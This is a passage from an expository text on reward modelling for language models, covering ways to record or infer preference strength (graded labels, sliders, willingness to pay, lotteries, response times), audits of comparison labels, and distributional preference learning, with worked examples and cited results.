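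Such features can strongly affect labels. In a study by Tripathi and colleagues, a change of tone reversed about a third of the model judges' comparisons. A reward model trained on those labels would learn to reward the change of tone.

Training pairs in which the shorter answer is the accurate one would correct the weights in the example. The rejected answers also need to be good enough to make the choice informative. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that if they are all obviously bad, the reward model may learn crude preferences about format or refusals and miss subtle differences in truthfulness. Benchmarks can have the same flaw. In RewardBench, a widely used test of whether reward models prefer the better of two responses, the preferred mathematics solutions put the final answer in a box, while the rejected ones put it after an "Answer" heading. A reward model could pass by recognising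 the format, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues point out that such artefacts can bias the results.

Developers can reduce the guesswork by asking about each quality separately. The HelpSteer2 annotators rated every response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, or ten ratings per pair before the comparison itself. These ratings let a developer see whether longer responses are also rated more helpful, and decide how much length should matter. But the extra ratings did not improve accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark, where a reward model trained on all five qualities scored 92.4 and one trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0.

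Someone also has to decide how to combine the qualities. The legal reward model described earlier uses a fixed order for questions that the documents can answer: whether the response attempts an answer, whether the documents support it, correctness, then completeness. The first quality on which two responses differ decides the pair, and the dataset records that quality, so the reason for every label is explicit. However, even a large advantage in completeness cannot outweigh a difference in correctness. The rule also produced many ties, which the developers discarded, leaving 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons.

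Written explanations can cover reasons that nobody thought to list in advance, but they are expensive. For HelpSteer3, three to five annotators per pair each wrote 10 to 50 words, which adds up to at least 1.2 million words across more than 40,000 pairs.

It is less clear that reward models benefit from annotators' written reasons. Using the HelpSteer2 data, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained a language model to write out the annotators' reasons before naming the better response. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while the same kind of model trained to name only the winner scored 90.0. The reasons seemed to help slightly with difficult chat comparisons (82.2 against 80.0) and to hurt on mathematics and code (84.9 against 90.9). A sentence or two may be too short to explain why a proof fails, and annotators may not know what swayed them. RewardBench is also a poor test of the main benefit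 one would hope for, because it gives full credit to a model that picks the right response for the wrong reason.

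## Recording or inferring how strong a preference is

A written reason can explain a choice without showing how strong the preference is. To measure that strength, a developer can ask labelers to rate it on a graded scale or slider, put a monetary value on it, or choose between gambles. The developer can instead infer it from data the labeling already produces, such as how long each choice took or how many labelers agreed.

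An earlier example is a useful test of these methods. Option A is always worth 1, while option B is worth 10 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest. A wins 60% of comparisons by 1 point, and B wins 40% by 9 points. Bradley–Terry scores rank A higher, although B is worth 3 points more on average. A method that captures strength of preference should rank B higher.

### Graded scales

Annotators for Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference dataset marked the better of two responses as "slightly better", "better" or "much better". Wang and colleagues numbered these strengths 1, 2 and 3, and tested two ways of using the number, m, in training. If d is the better response's score minus the other's, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is −ln σ(d).

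The margin loss, which the developers of Meta's Llama 2 introduced in 2023, subtracts the strength from the score gap:

−ln σ(d − m).

At d = 1, the loss is 0.69 for a "slightly better" label and 2.13 for a "much better" one, so training pushes the scores further apart when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss, which Wang and colleagues propose, multiplies instead:

−m × ln σ(d).

This is the same as counting a "much better" label as three "slightly better" labels.

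Neither loss ever reaches zero, so the gap fitted to a single label still depends on what stops it from growing. The table uses the penalty on large gaps described earlier, with λ = 0.1.

| Label | Gap under the margin loss | Gap under the scaled loss |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Better | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Much better | 3.6 | 2.4 |

Both losses put the gaps in the right order, but neither makes the gap for "much better" three times as large as the gap for "slightly better". That ratio was arbitrary anyway, because the developer chose the numbers 1, 2 and 3.

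The two losses differ more when labels conflict. In the test example, suppose labelers call A "slightly better" when it wins and B "much better" when it wins. The scaled loss gives B's 40% of the labels three times the weight, so they outweigh A's 60% and B leads by ln 2, or 0.69. Under the margin loss, A still leads by 0.40, almost exactly its lead without any information on strength. A larger margin increases a label's effect on the scores only up to a limit, so even an infinite margin for B's wins would leave A ahead by 0.31.

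The scaled loss also fails if the stakes exceed the top of the scale. The risky option discussed earlier gains 1 in 95% of cases and loses 100 in the other 5%. If "much better" is the strongest rating labelers can give, the gains count for 0.95 and the losses for 0.15, so the risky option still wins easily.

Wang and colleagues trained reward models with each loss, starting either from scratch or from a model that had already learned to predict helpfulness ratings, and compared them on RewardBench.

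| Loss | From scratch | After training on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss did best in both columns, and the margin loss added little or nothing. That fits the calculation above, but the differences are small and the scores have no error bars. The results suggest that strength labels help a reward model rank responses correctly. Because RewardBench checks only which of two responses scores higher, they don't show whether the gaps between the model's scores match how strongly people prefer one response to another.

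Annotators often disagree about how strong a preference is. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. It was 0.49 for the raw answers and rose to 0.84 when the team kept only the three most similar answers for each pair and dropped pairs where even those three were far apart. Discarding the answers that differ most is bound to raise agreement, so the higher figure is little evidence of how well the annotators agreed.

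The filter can also remove the strong preferences that a strength scale should capture. Suppose five annotators compare the two Pell Grant answers. Four slightly prefer the one without the grant, and the fifth, who has a low income, strongly prefers the one with it. The filter keeps the three most similar ratings, which are all "slightly better without", so the strong preference disappears from the data.

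Graded comparisons may also add less to plain ratings than one would hope. The strength labels correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two responses' helpfulness ratings. However, the same annotators rated the responses just before comparing them, and probably tried to be consistent.

### Sliders

A slider can record more levels of preference than three labels can. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) used one to teach a robot how a particular person wants it to serve a drink. The person watches two paths, P and Q, and moves the slider anywhere from −1 (strong preference for Q) to 1 (strong preference for P). With steps of 0.1, the slider has 21 positions, so an answer conveys at most 4.4 bits, compared with at most 1 bit for a plain choice and 1.6 bits if there is also an "about equal" button.

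The method assumes that the slider position is proportional to the difference in reward:

position = (r(P) − r(Q)) / (α × δ),

with a maximum of 1 and a minimum of −1. Here δ is the largest reward gap between any two paths, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, describes how readily the person pushes the slider to the end. For a gap half as large as δ, someone with α = 1 stops at 0.5, someone with α = 0.7 stops at 0.71, and someone with α = 0.5 goes all the way to 1. The robot doesn't know α or δ, so it estimates their product along with the person's preferences.

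The reward is a weighted sum of features that an expert picked, such as speed and distance from the stove. Suppose P is one unit faster than Q but passes one unit closer to the stove. If the person only chooses P, the robot learns that speed has the larger weight. If the person puts the slider at 0.5, the robot learns that the weights differ by exactly half of α × δ. If the person puts the slider at the end, the robot learns only a minimum for the difference.

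Real answers are noisy, so the robot uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each possible set of weights after every answer. As with the other forms of comparison in Bıyık's thesis, it can choose its next question based on how much information the answer is expected to provide.

Wilde and colleagues prove that, if people make no errors, sliders never have a larger worst-case error than choices on the same questions. Every slider position also reveals the choice, so it rules out at least as many weights. The proof doesn't cover noisy answers, but the robot also learned better from sliders in a driving simulation and in two studies with real users. Wilde and colleagues accept that plain choices need the simplest interface and the least mental effort.

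These results may not carry over to chatbots. The robot learns one person's preferences for one task, so all of that person's answers share a scale. A labeler who judges both poems and medical advice may use a new scale for each prompt, and push the slider to the end both for a much better rhyme and for a corrected drug dose. The slider positions would then show how large a difference is for that kind of prompt, but not whether the rhyme or the dose matters more.

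### Willingness to pay

Labelers can express the strength of a preference in money, a unit they can use for every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum, who proved that choices within prompts cannot always identify the best model, asked labelers to rank two responses and state the most they would pay to get the better one instead of the worse. In some versions, labelers instead valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. The resulting dataset, CardinalPrefs, covers more than 25,000 pairs. Labelers reported that naming an amount added about 6% to 10% to the time for each pair.

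For a stated amount w, the reward model minimises

(r(winner) − r(loser) − w)².

When people give different amounts for the same pair, the best-fitting gap is the average of those amounts, counting amounts that favour the second response as negative. In the test example, if the amounts match the true differences, the average is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 9 = −3, so B correctly leads by 3. However, one mistyped amount can move the average a long way.

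Whitfill and Slocum also adapted DPO to this loss and call the result cardinal DPO (CDPO). They prove that a reward model trained on enough accurate amounts leads to the best feasible model, provided each extra dollar is worth the same to a person as the last.

#### Tests of willingness to pay

In one experiment, people could judge whole models because the two models differed on only three prompts. Labelers compared the responses to each prompt, stated an amount for each, and then said which model they preferred overall. With so few prompts, DPO reduces to counting wins, and CDPO to adding up the amounts.

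CDPO chose a model the labeler liked at least as much as the other in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases, so using strength of preference seldom changed the choice. When it did, the change was usually an improvement. The reported percentages imply that the labeler preferred CDPO's choice in 32 of the 48 cases, preferred DPO's in 4, and had no preference in 12.

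This is the most direct evidence that stated amounts predict what people want overall, but it has two weaknesses. The same people gave the amounts and the overall verdicts, so they may have reached their verdicts by adding up their own figures. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after seeing promising results.

In a second experiment, a reward model replaced the labelers. CDPO received the exact score gap for each pair, while DPO received only the winner. CDPO's policy ended with a 50% larger gain in average reward than DPO's, and did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO's did after 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that CDPO would still be better with a tenth of the data. But the score gaps contained no human error, and the same kind of reward model supplied the labels and judged the results. The experiment shows how useful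 perfect information about strength would be, and human labels could probably do no better than that.

The third experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on the human data. Every row of the table except the last shows how often the trained model favoured the response that people preferred.

| Test | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
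| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet sorted the pairs into substance and style. CDPO was less accurate on style and more accurate where people would pay more, which is the pattern one would hope for. But across all pairs, both models were barely more accurate than chance. The win rate on Arena-Hard rose by more than half, yet the model still lost about 94% of the time, and Whitfill and Slocum report no significance test for these results.

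The results also changed a lot with β. At β = 0.01, CDPO favoured the preferred response in 65% of pairs and DPO in 50%. At β = 0.25, both did so in only 34%, which is worse than guessing. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, the two methods differed by less than half a point. The human data provide some evidence that stated amounts steer training towards important differences, but don't yet show that this produces a good chatbot.

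#### What the amounts measure

Whitfill and Slocum also checked whether the amounts contained information that choices lack. On new pairs, the squared error in predicting the amounts was 56% lower for CDPO than for DPO. Part of this advantage arises because CDPO trains on squared error, so it learns to predict small gaps when the amounts are hard to predict, which lowers the error even if the amounts are very noisy.

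They also argue that Bradley–Terry must be wrong because the amounts don't follow its logistic curve. This argument is even weaker, because the curve describes how answers about one pair vary, while their data show how amounts vary across thousands of different pairs.

Labelers did not actually pay the amounts they named, though Whitfill and Slocum cite evidence that hypothetical and real payments are often fairly similar. Doubling every amount would do no harm because only relative sizes matter, but exaggerating some kinds of improvement more than others would. For example, labelers might name large sums for accurate medical advice because it sounds important, but small ones for a better joke that they would really enjoy. They are also pricing answers to other people's questions, so a labeler with no sick child has to imagine what a parent would pay. For future work, Whitfill and Slocum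 suggest giving labelers a fixed budget to spread over many prompts, which might make them weigh one improvement against another more carefully.

Differences in wealth are another problem, since a richer labeler may name a higher price for the same improvement. The proposed solution is to divide each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation, which measures how widely they vary. This works if everyone labels a similar mix of prompts. But suppose one labeler sees medical questions, with amounts that vary by about 50 dollars, and another sees poems, with amounts that vary by about 2 dollars. After the division, a 50-dollar improvement to a medical answer counts the same as a 2-dollar improvement to a poem, so the amounts no longer show how much more one matters than the other, which was the reason for using money.

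Five people, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, labeled the dataset, with only one of them labeling each training pair. On a small set of shared pairs, they agreed about 67% of the time. Whitfill and Slocum say the target is the developer's own preferences, so they don't need a representative sample of the public. But the developer still has to trust that the five hired labelers' sense of what matters is close to its own.

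### Choices between lotteries

A labeler who finds it hard to name a price can choose between gambles instead. Suppose one change to a model would certainly improve a poem, and another would have probability p of correcting a dangerous answer about a drug. As in the earlier lotteries, the developer adjusts p until the labeler has no preference between the two changes. If that happens at p = 1%, the labeler values the correction 100 times as much as the better poem. This puts both prompts on one scale without involving money or wealth.

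The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss can fit the answers if each gamble's expected score replaces the score of a single output. The d in the formula becomes the difference between the two expected scores, here

p × (gap for the drug answer) − (gap for the poem).

The developer has to vary p to learn much. If p is always 100%, almost everyone will choose the correction, and the developer will learn only that it matters more.

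The main drawback is the number of questions. Suppose the developer knows only that the right value of p lies between 0.1% and 100%. Four well-chosen questions narrow this to a range whose top is about 1.5 times its bottom, if every answer is right. If the labeler answers wrongly 10% of the time, all four are right only 66% of the time. Asking for an amount of money instead takes one extra answer per pair.

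People also find small probabilities hard to judge. Under a common version of cumulative prospect theory, they treat a 1% chance as if it were about 5.5%. A labeler who does this and has no preference at p = 1% values the correction only about 18 times as much as the better poem, so the developer would overestimate its importance more than fivefold. The error is largest for rare, serious outcomes, which are the main reason to use lotteries. Whitfill and Slocum mention lottery choices only as a possible future method, so the approach has a sound theory but no comparable test on a chatbot.

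### Response times

All the methods so far ask labelers for something extra, whereas response times can be recorded without any more work from them. Psychologists have long known that people tend to decide faster when they strongly prefer one option. The drift–diffusion model explains this by supposing that a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it reaches a threshold in favour of one. The evidence builds up faster when the difference in utility is larger.

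In the simplest version, with the thresholds and the noise both set to 1, a utility gap of v gives

probability of choosing the better option = 1 / (1 + exp(−2v))

average decision time = tanh(v) / v,

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as v grows.

| Utility gap | Share choosing the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 6 | 99.999% | 0.17 |

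The first formula is Bradley–Terry with the gap doubled. As the gap v grows from 3 to 6, the choices hardly change, but the decision time halves. Response times could therefore help measure strong preferences, which are the hardest to infer from choices alone. In this version of the model, subtracting the rival's share of choices from the better option's share and dividing by the average decision time gives exactly v.

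The times in the formula include only the decision, but a labeler also has to read two texts, which may take a minute, and may pause during the task. Some people are also faster than others. According to *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), earlier methods often relied on an explicit drift–diffusion model or on the same relationship between time and preference strength for everyone. Some also needed repeated questions or a fixed set of options, which are rare in language model training, where most pairs appear once.

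### ResponseRank

The method that Kaufmann and colleagues propose uses only the order of the response times, and only where the times are comparable. It has four steps:

1. Group comparisons for which time should mean roughly the same thing, such as those from one labeler.
2. Within each group, sort the comparisons from the fastest to the slowest. The fastest should show the strongest preference.
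3. Add an imaginary item with a score of zero at the bottom of the list.
4. Fit the Plackett–Luce model to the list, using the winner's score minus the loser's as the score of each comparison.

The items in this ranking are whole comparisons instead of outputs. The imaginary item at the bottom makes the fit favour positive gaps, where the winner scores higher than the loser.

Suppose a labeler makes three choices in 2, 5 and 12 seconds, and a reward model gives them score gaps of 2, 1 and 0.5. The probability of the observed order, with the imaginary item last, is

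7.39/12.76 × 2.72/5.37 × 1.65/2.65 ≈ 18%,

where 7.39, 2.72 and 1.65 are the exponentials of the three gaps. If the model had the gaps the wrong way round, with 0.5 for the fastest choice and 2 for the slowest, the probability would be about 3%. The ordinary Bradley–Terry likelihood is 40% in both cases, because it ignores the times. If a group contains only one comparison, ResponseRank reduces to Bradley–Terry, so a developer can mix pairs with and without times.

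The order of the gaps alone can distinguish the two readers from the first example about autumn leaves. Reader 1 has a small gap between answers A and B and a large one between B and C, while Reader 2 has the reverse. If each reader takes longer over the pair with the smaller gap, we can tell them apart by which pair took longer. With enough different options, the order of all the gaps can determine their relative sizes.

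#### Simulated response times

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data, where they knew the true utilities. Each simulated labeler worked at a different speed, and each training set had at most 50 comparisons. ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% as many comparisons to match Bradley–Terry trained on the full data. The table gives the share of new choices that each method predicted correctly when trained on all the data, averaged over 100 runs.

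| How the simulation produced choices and times | Bradley–Terry | ResponseRank | ResponseRank with shuffled times |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 77.7% | 82.1% | 69.0% |
| Bradley–Terry errors and noisy times | 76.9% | 80.8% | 67.3% |
| Drift–diffusion model | 76.3% | 77.7% | 67.2% |

The sizes of the fitted gaps also matched the true ones better, as measured by the Pearson Distance Correlation, which the same paper introduces. But the advantage in accuracy was smallest under the drift–diffusion model, the most realistic of the three. The last column shows that ResponseRank also carries a risk, because it does much worse than a method that ignores response times if those times are unrelated to strength of preference.

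#### Human labels

That problem occurred when Kaufmann and colleagues used human data from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared about 10,000 pairs of chatbot responses. Four people judged each pair and marked their preference as slight or clear, and the dataset recorded how long they took. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on one randomly chosen label per pair and tried several signals for ordering the comparisons. The scores below are averages over 30 runs on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench.

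| Signal for ordering comparisons | Score |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary Bradley–Terry) | 52.6% |
| Agreement among the four labelers | 55.6% |
| Stated strength, slight or clear | 53.2% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Random order | 47.7% |

Response times were no more useful than a random order, and both were worse than no signal. The recorded time included writing justifications and answering other questions, which probably hid the time spent on the choice itself. Times had a correlation of 0.47 with text length for a typical labeler, but only −0.08 with agreement among labelers, so they mostly reflected how much there was to read. Sorting responses by length as well didn't solve the problem. A simpler task, in which people only click on the better answer, might give more useful times, but this hasn't been tested.

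Using the stated strengths gave a gain of 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). This test of graded scales is more recent than HelpSteer2-Preference and less encouraging. However, MultiPref has only two grades, and the method treated a third of the comparisons as ordinary ones because they had no partner with a different grade.

Agreement among annotators worked best as a signal of preference strength. To calculate it, Kaufmann and colleagues counted a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, subtracted the total for the other response, and divided by four. Three clear votes against one slight vote give (3 − 0.5)/4, or about 0.63. With this signal, ResponseRank needed about 30% fewer pairs to match Bradley–Terry's final score.

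Those savings count only pairs. The agreement score needs four labels per pair, so 70% as many pairs take 2.8 times as many labels. A developer with a fixed budget might do better to collect one label each on many more pairs, but the experiment didn't compare the two approaches. The extra labels alone don't explain the gain, though. When Kaufmann and colleagues used the same agreement scores as target probabilities in the Bradley–Terry loss, performance improved by only 0.5 points, which was not significant.

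The method tolerates some noise in the agreement scores, but with half of them shuffled, it performed worse than ordinary Bradley–Terry. Ranking comparisons in groups of two instead of about five made it more robust to noise but reduced its gain when the scores were reliable.

#### Simulated control tasks

None of the language experiments trained a chatbot on the resulting scores. Kaufmann and colleagues did train policies for three simulated robots and a driving task, but they calculated both the preferred clip and the strength of the preference from the true rewards, not from human labels or real response times.

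Without added noise, ResponseRank led to a higher final reward than Bradley–Terry on three of the four tasks. The largest difference was for a swimming robot, which averaged 168 with ResponseRank and 21 with Bradley–Terry, but the results varied so much over five runs that this gap is uncertain. For a walking robot, ResponseRank did slightly worse without noise and clearly worse on average when the rewards were noisy (2,042 against 2,979 at a medium noise level). ResponseRank did better on the swimming and driving tasks at every noise level, but only the driving results were similar from run to run. Knowing the strength of preferences may improve a policy, but five runs per task are too few to establish this.

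#### Easy choices and important ones

Even clean measurements of response time and agreement would, like choice frequencies, reflect how easily people can see which option is better rather than how much better it is. ResponseRank would treat a spelling mistake that everyone rejects within seconds as more important than a costly tax error that few labelers notice. A developer could check for this problem by asking labelers how much they would pay to get the better response in a sample of comparisons, then seeing whether the quick, unanimous choices are also the valuable ones.

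## Checking what a set of comparisons has lost

A developer can ask labelers what they would pay for the better response as part of a wider audit of its existing comparisons. In that audit, the developer checks the labels first, then the reward model's scores, and then the trained policy. The labels come first because a measured strength of preference means little if the same person would choose differently next week.

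### Relabeling a sample of pairs

The developer first has some pairs labeled again, both by the people who labeled them before and by other people. This separates inconsistency from lasting disagreement. If two people disagree on 37% of pairs, and one person who sees the same pair twice changes their answer 20% of the time, lasting differences between people account for the other 17 percentage points.

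Estimating people's preference on a single pair precisely takes many labels. If ten people split 6–4, the 95% confidence interval for the true share who prefer the winner is about 26% to 88%. With 100 labels split 60–40, it narrows to about 50% to 70%. Getting to plus or minus 5 points takes about 370 labels.

Averages over many pairs take far fewer labels to estimate. If 400 pairs each go once more to the original labeler and once to someone else, the resulting 800 labels are enough to estimate the 17-point figure to within about 6 points. The average may hide a few pairs on which people are deeply divided.

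The second request should come late enough for people to have forgotten their first answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use stored information about a user, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They were so inconsistent on pairs they had marked "slightly better" that the researchers tested models only on "much better" pairs. Ten people is a small sample, but the result suggests that weak preferences are the least stable, so leaving them out makes people look more decided than they are.

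People may change their answer to a repeated comparison for several reasons. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. It accepts that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak but real preference for it. But the choices may also depend on something the reward model shouldn't learn, such as which response came first or how the question was worded. To test for an order effect, a developer can swap the responses in half of the repeated pairs. If people switch to the other response more often after a swap than after a plain repeat, the order is affecting the labels.

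Repeating comparisons does not reveal whether labelers read the instructions differently. One labeler may always take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may always take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both will answer consistently, so their disagreement will look like a difference in values. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the remedy for different readings is to improve the question, whereas a real difference in values may call for personalising the system. Interviewing a few labelers about how they understood the task can help distinguish the two.

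Removing inconsistent annotators without checking what else changes is risky. In rating data, Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing people at random would also reverse some close majorities, so inconsistency may not explain the whole 18.6%. The people removed may also hold different views from those who remain, in which case removing them changes which views the data represent.

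Labels from several people on the same pair show whether it is contested. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual annotations behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where everyone either called a tie or had only a slight preference. Three of the researchers read 50 contested pairs from each dataset to identify the causes. Length contributed to the disagreement in 38% of the sampled MultiPref pairs and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. Errors in the responses contributed in 14% and 24% of the sampled pairs, respectively.

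Most of this disagreement looks like a matter of taste. But the researchers inferred the causes from the texts and had no repeat answers from the same people, so they may have mistaken some noise for taste.

The contested pairs can also be used for a first test of the reward model. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict HelpSteer2's combined ratings, which run from 1 to 5, and measured the average difference between its scores for the two responses in a pair.

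| Annotators' judgements | Average gap in predicted rating |
|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 1.57 |
| Mostly called a tie | 0.86 |
| Disagreed on the winner | 1.22 |
| Disagreed, with strong preferences on both sides | 1.34 |

The gap in the last row is 85% as large as the gap for pairs with an agreed winner. It should be one of the smallest, because strong preferences on opposite sides largely cancel out in an average. A policy trained on these scores would learn to take one side of a dispute almost as firmly as it follows a consensus.

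### Comparing reward gaps with stated strength

For the second check, the developer measures how strongly labelers prefer one response to the other in a small sample of pairs kept out of training. Labelers can state this strength as an amount of money or use another method described earlier, as long as the unit means the same thing for every prompt. The developer then tests whether the reward model's scores differ more for pairs with stronger stated preferences.

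Kaufmann and colleagues designed the Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC) for this purpose. For two randomly chosen outputs X and Y, let u be true utility and r the fitted score. Then

PDC = correlation between |u(X) − u(Y)| and |r(X) − r(Y)|.

The vertical bars mean only the size of each gap counts, not which output is ahead. A value of 1 means the fitted gaps rise in a straight line with the true ones, and 0 means the two are uncorrelated.

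Reader 1 from the first example valued the four answers about autumn leaves at 10, 9, 2 and 1, so the gaps for the pairs AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD are 1, 8, 9, 7, 8 and 1. A reward model that gives the answers Reader 2's utilities of 10, 3, 2 and 1 has gaps of 7, 8, 9, 1, 2 and 1. The PDC is the correlation between these two lists of gaps. Subtracting each list's average from its entries, multiplying the matching results and adding them up gives 17.3. Dividing this by the square root of the product of the two lists' sums of squared deviations, √(67.3 × 69.3) or 68.3, gives a PDC of 0.25. The table compares this model with four others.

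| Scores for A, B, C, D | Pairs in the right order | PDC |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 7.5, 4, 3.5 | 6 of 6 | 1.00 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 6 of 6 | 0.76 |
| 10, 3, 2, 1 | 6 of 6 | 0.25 |
| 9, 10, 2, 1 | 5 of 6 | 0.97 |
| 1, 2, 9, 10 | 0 of 6 | 1.00 |

The first three models are equally accurate, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. But the third would lead to bad decisions for Reader 1 whenever the system had to weigh a small loss against a large one. The last model ranks every pair backwards and still has a perfect PDC, so a developer needs to check both accuracy and PDC.

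Calibration error, the difference between predicted and actual choice probabilities, isn't a good substitute either. Doubling every score changes it, even though a developer can cancel the doubling by also doubling β, the penalty weight. It also doesn't distinguish mistakes about the direction of a gap from mistakes about its size. Kaufmann and colleagues showed this by corrupting perfect predictions for 1,000 simulated items in two ways. Reversing the direction of some gaps worsened calibration error but left the PDC at its maximum, while shuffling the sizes of the gaps worsened both.

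The evenly spaced scores in the second row contain only the order of the answers, yet their PDC is 0.76, because answers further apart in a ranking also tend to be further apart in value. A PDC clearly above 0 is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned something about the size of gaps, though Kaufmann and colleagues use it that way. A better test is whether the reward model's PDC is higher than that of evenly spaced scores in the same order.

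True utilities are rarely available outside simulations. For real data, Kaufmann and colleagues suggest fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the full dataset and treating its scores as the truth when testing models trained on less data. This test measures how efficiently a method learns, but not what the comparisons left out. If labelers reject a spelling mistake as reliably as a dangerous medical error, the full-data scores will also penalize both mistakes equally. Stated preference strengths can expose this error because they aren't derived from the comparisons.

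Stated strengths are noisy, which limits how high the correlation can go. If the strengths people state on two occasions have a correlation of 0.5, even a perfect reward model can correlate with them at only about √0.5, or 0.71. Some labelers should therefore state their strengths twice. The sample also needs to be large enough, since a correlation of 0.5 measured on 100 pairs is compatible with true values from about 0.34 to 0.63.

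The developer should also calculate the PDC both within each type of prompt and across all types. A reward model could track the strength of preferences well among poems and among medical answers, but make the reward gaps between poems ten times too large. Only the calculation across both types would reveal this mistake.

### Looking for hidden context

If reward gaps don't match stated strengths, one possible reason is that people judged by criteria that weren't in the reward model's input. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning (DPL) as a way to look for signs of this in the comparisons themselves. An ordinary reward model gives each output a single score, while a DPL model gives it a range of possible utilities with a probability for each.

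In the mean-and-variance version, the range is a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ. If people preferred A to B, the loss is

−ln Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. This is Thurstone's model with a separate amount of variation for each output. The categorical version instead spreads each output's probability over a fixed list of utility values, which allows curves of any shape. Its loss is

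−ln(P(A's value is higher) + ½ × P(the values are equal)),

with the two values drawn independently.

Comparing an output with several rivals can show how widely its utility varies, which a single pair can't do. Suppose an output with an average utility of 0 is compared with two rivals, one averaging −1 and the other 1, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the output's own standard deviation is also 0.5, it beats the weaker rival 92% of the time and the stronger one 8% of the time. If its standard deviation is 3, the rates are 63% and 37%. When an output's utility varies widely, its win rate therefore changes little with the quality of the rival.

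To summarise a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues use

r² = variance of the averages / (variance of the averages + average of the variances).

If the outputs' average utilities have a variance of 3 and a typical output's own utility has a variance of 1, r² is 0.75, so the model attributes a quarter of the variation in utility to hidden context. More data does not remove this variation, which reflects differences in how people judged.

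The method was tested on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. For half of the comparisons, labelers chose the more helpful and honest response, and for the other half they chose the less harmful one. The models' input never included which instruction applied.

| Training data | r², mean-and-variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 0.77 | 0.53 |
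| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the conflict, since r² was lowest for the combined data. The absolute values are harder to interpret because an r² of 0.53 corresponds to one instruction in the categorical column and two in the other, so a developer should compare datasets using the same version. A low r² can result from either conflicting criteria or careless labeling, and a developer needs the repeated labels from the first check to tell which.

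DPL also can't recover the size of a difference if the labels contain no information about it. In the earlier example, A is always worth 1 and B is worth either 10 or 0. The categorical loss depends only on which value is higher, so changing the 10 to a 2 would leave it the same, even though B's average would fall below A's. The fitted average for B is therefore arbitrary unless other outputs have values between 2 and 10.

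Siththaranjan and colleagues also used the ranges to make a reward model more cautious. They scored each answer by its 1% quantile, the value that its utility falls below only 1% of the time, instead of by its average. For a bell curve, this is 2.33 standard deviations below the average. Suppose a harmful answer has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, because some labelers rewarded its helpfulness and others penalized the harm. A refusal has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful answer has the higher average, but the refusal has the higher 1% quantile, at −0.2 compared with −1.5.

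On prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, a standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one about 25% of the time. The categorical DPL model did so 32% of the time when scored by its average, but only 13% when scored by its 1% quantile. On ordinary helpfulness comparisons, the DPL model was 66% accurate with either score, close to the standard model's 68%. These 2023 results use attack prompts from that time and show only which of two prepared answers a reward model preferred. A policy trained on the low quantile might find harmful answers for which the model predicts too narrow a range of scores.

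Caution also has a drawback when the possible gain is large. Judging options by their 1% quantile rightly rules out the earlier option that gains 1 in 95% of cases and loses 100 in the other 5%, but it would still rule out that option if the gain were 1,000. In the example with A and B, it leads to choosing A, which is worth less on average.

Zhang and colleagues later tested a related idea. They trained reward models that predict a distribution, using every annotator's label instead of the majority label. They measured how well a model detects disagreement by the probability that it gives a randomly chosen contested pair a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen pair that annotators agreed on. Guessing would score 0.5. Their models scored 0.16 higher than standard ones. This supports using distributions to find disagreement in real annotations, but it doesn't test whether low quantiles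 make a trained chatbot safer.

### Evaluating the trained policy

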